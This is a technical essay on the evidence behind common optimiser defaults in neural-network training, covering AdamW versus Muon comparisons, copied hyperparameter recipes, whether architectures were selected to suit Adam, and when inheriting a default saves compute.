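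Sweeping only the learning rate is also a weak way to rank two optimisers. In *AdamW or Muon?*, the blogger lucaslingle trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 26 billion tokens, trying learning rates a factor of two apart and extending the range whenever the best value lay at its edge. Both optimisers used a weight decay of 0.1 and a batch size tuned for AdamW. The best losses were 2.516 for AdamW and 2.514 for Muon. lucaslingle calls this a nontrivial margin, but it is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.0027 between seeds in the small model measured earlier. He or she also acknowledges that the batch size may have put Muon at a disadvantage.

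The advice to judge runs only at the end of training rests on cases where ignoring it led to a wrong conclusion. Orabona's *Understanding Adam and AdamW through Proximal Updates, Scale-Freeness, and Relaxed Smoothness* gives an example that affected the whole field. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra computing power on larger models rather than more training data. They had used the same number of training tokens and the same learning-rate schedule for every model. The DeepMind researchers behind the Chinchilla value later pointed out that this underestimates what a model can learn from less data, since a run designed for fewer tokens would have lowered its learning rate sooner. As a result, the 2020 rule recommended too little data for each model.

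The advice to retune the baseline has similar support, since adjusting only the learning rate of the GPT-3 recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. Warnings like these need less evidence than defaults, because a few clear failures can justify a small precaution, while a default has to work on most of the tasks it is meant for.

### How rules last without much evidence

Many settings spread because people copy recipes along with code. *GradPower* (2025), which proposes raising gradients to a power before AdamW uses them, takes its baseline's beta1 of 0.9, beta2 of 0.95, weight decay of 0.1 and clipping threshold of 1 from Meta's LLaMA models. It searches only the learning rate, and gives the new method the same settings as the baseline. The AdamW runs by lucaslingle used the same two betas and weight decay. Agreement between recipes copied from one source is not independent confirmation, so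 ten such recipes provide only one piece of evidence.

Some copied defaults hold up when tested. In Wen and colleagues' AdamW sweep at 300 million weights, changing three of them made little difference. Using a beta2 of 0.95 instead of 0.98 raised the loss by 0.005, removing gradient clipping or doubling its threshold changed the loss by 0.001, and values of eps between 10^-25 and 10^-10 gave losses within 0.002 of one another.

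Those sweeps don't include PyTorch's default eps of 10^-8. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) uses that default and supports it with a recommendation from Everett and colleagues for models below a billion weights. The default doesn't extend to other methods or tasks. Semenov and colleagues note that the inventors of ADOPT, a variant of Adam, recommend 10^-6. The best value varied by ten orders of magnitude across the workloads of Choi and colleagues.

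Copied defaults can hurt new optimisers more than they hurt AdamW. Kron beat AdamW only with a weight decay much larger than the usual 0.1, so a researcher who tried Kron with a standard AdamW recipe would probably have dropped it. Such failures are seldom published, a complaint Hugging Face has made about ablations, so the next researcher may repeat the mistake.

In slides for a talk, Kunstner (2026) describes optimiser design as an evolutionary algorithm. Researchers take an existing method, make a small change, run a benchmark and share the result. The slides list more than 80 methods, most named after Adam or its predecessor Adagrad. If the evaluation is good, this process can find good methods without anyone understanding why they work. Kunstner thinks researchers now propose methods faster than they can understand them.

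### Did researchers select networks that suit Adam?

Orabona argued in a December 2020 blog post that researchers may have adapted their networks to Adam. Adam might then look like the best optimiser because "we only keep using neural network architectures where Adam works". Researchers usually try a new design with Adam first and drop it if it trains badly, even if it would have trained well with another method.

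A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose researchers try 100 designs, and let q be a design's score with SGD and d the improvement from using Adam instead. Assume that d averages zero, so that Adam is no better than SGD overall, and that q and d vary independently with the same standard deviation s. If researchers train every design with Adam and keep the best, the winner scores about 2.51 * sqrt(2) * s, or 3.5s, above the average design. Half of that lead comes from d, so Adam will beat SGD by about 1.8s on the design everyone goes on to use. This is the winner's curse again, applied to networks instead of hyperparameters.

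Mark Schmidt (2025; not the Schmidt of the 2021 optimiser benchmark), in *Why does Adam work so well for LLMs?*, objects to the idea that Adam does well because model designs have been adapted to it. Designs for vision have been changing too, yet Adam doesn't usually beat SGD on vision benchmarks. Schmidt attributes most of Adam's advantage on language to the data. A few words are very common, but most are rare. SGD learns slowly about the rare ones, while Adam makes similar progress on all words. Adam also pulled ahead on handwritten digits when many rare labels were added to the dataset, and on a linear model with artificial labels whose frequencies fell as 1/k. Nobody could have adapted the design of a linear model to Adam, so at least part of Adam's advantage must have another source. The explanation isn't complete, since Schmidt notes that Adam also beats SGD on graph neural networks,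 whose labels are not distributed this way.

*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) keeps the data fixed and changes the network step by step, from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that trains better with SGD, towards ConvNeXt, a 2022 design that borrows from transformers. Three changes were enough to shift the advantage to Adam: a different normalisation layer, a smoother activation function, and convolutions that process each channel separately. Orabona's argument predicts this result, because ConvNeXt's designers chose their changes while training with AdamW. The result also weakens Schmidt's objection, because vision networks did change, and at least one of the newer ones trains better with Adam.

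In the same study, however, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger image collection, did about 12 per cent better with SGD. If researchers had simply selected designs that suit Adam, its advantage should have been clearest in transformers. The experiments also don't show why designs that suit Adam spread. Researchers may have adopted them for some unrelated benefit.

A direct test of Orabona's argument would have two teams select from the same pool of designs with the same budget, one scoring every candidate with tuned Adam and the other with tuned SGD. The teams would then train both winning designs with each optimiser, using fresh seeds. If Orabona is right, each design should do best with the optimiser used to select it. If Adam did better on both, its advantage would not depend on the selection. The same experiment with Muon in place of SGD would be more useful now, because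 many developers of large models are switching from AdamW to Muon while keeping designs chosen under AdamW.

### The case for a safe default

A default can be worth using even if it isn't optimal. Searching for a better setting is worthwhile only if the search takes less compute than the extra compute the default needs to match a tuned setting. In the weight-decay example with 520 million weights, that extra compute is about 20% of the main run. Trying just one other value at full size takes as much compute as the main run, so the default is the better choice for a single run.

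Tuning the learning rate can be worth close to the main run's compute, as with the GPT-3 recipe, but even then one extra full-size run would use about as much compute as it saves. A search on proxy models uses far less, about 7 per cent of the main run's compute in the GPT-3 experiment by Yang and colleagues. It can therefore be sensible to inherit a weight decay even when inheriting a learning rate would waste compute. People who will train similar models many times can justify more searching, since all the runs benefit from it.

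When each network can't be tuned separately, avoiding poor results matters more than getting the best ones. *Towards Robust Training in NNGPT AutoML Pipeline* (2026) compared six optimisers with three loss functions in an automated system that trains many different networks with fixed hyperparameters. Adam and AdamW gave the most consistent results. SGD with momentum did well with the standard classification loss on some networks but was less reliable with the other two losses. RMSProp was close to Adam on many classifiers but less stable on deep networks with batch normalisation. This is good evidence for using Adam when tuning is impossible, but because the hyperparameters were fixed, the results depend on the chosen values as much as on the update rules.

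Even a carefully chosen default fails on some tasks, as the best shared NadamW configuration did on at least three of the eight AlgoPerf workloads. A user can guard against this with a few short runs at learning rates above and below the default. If the best learning rate is at the edge of the range tested, the default probably came from a different kind of task.
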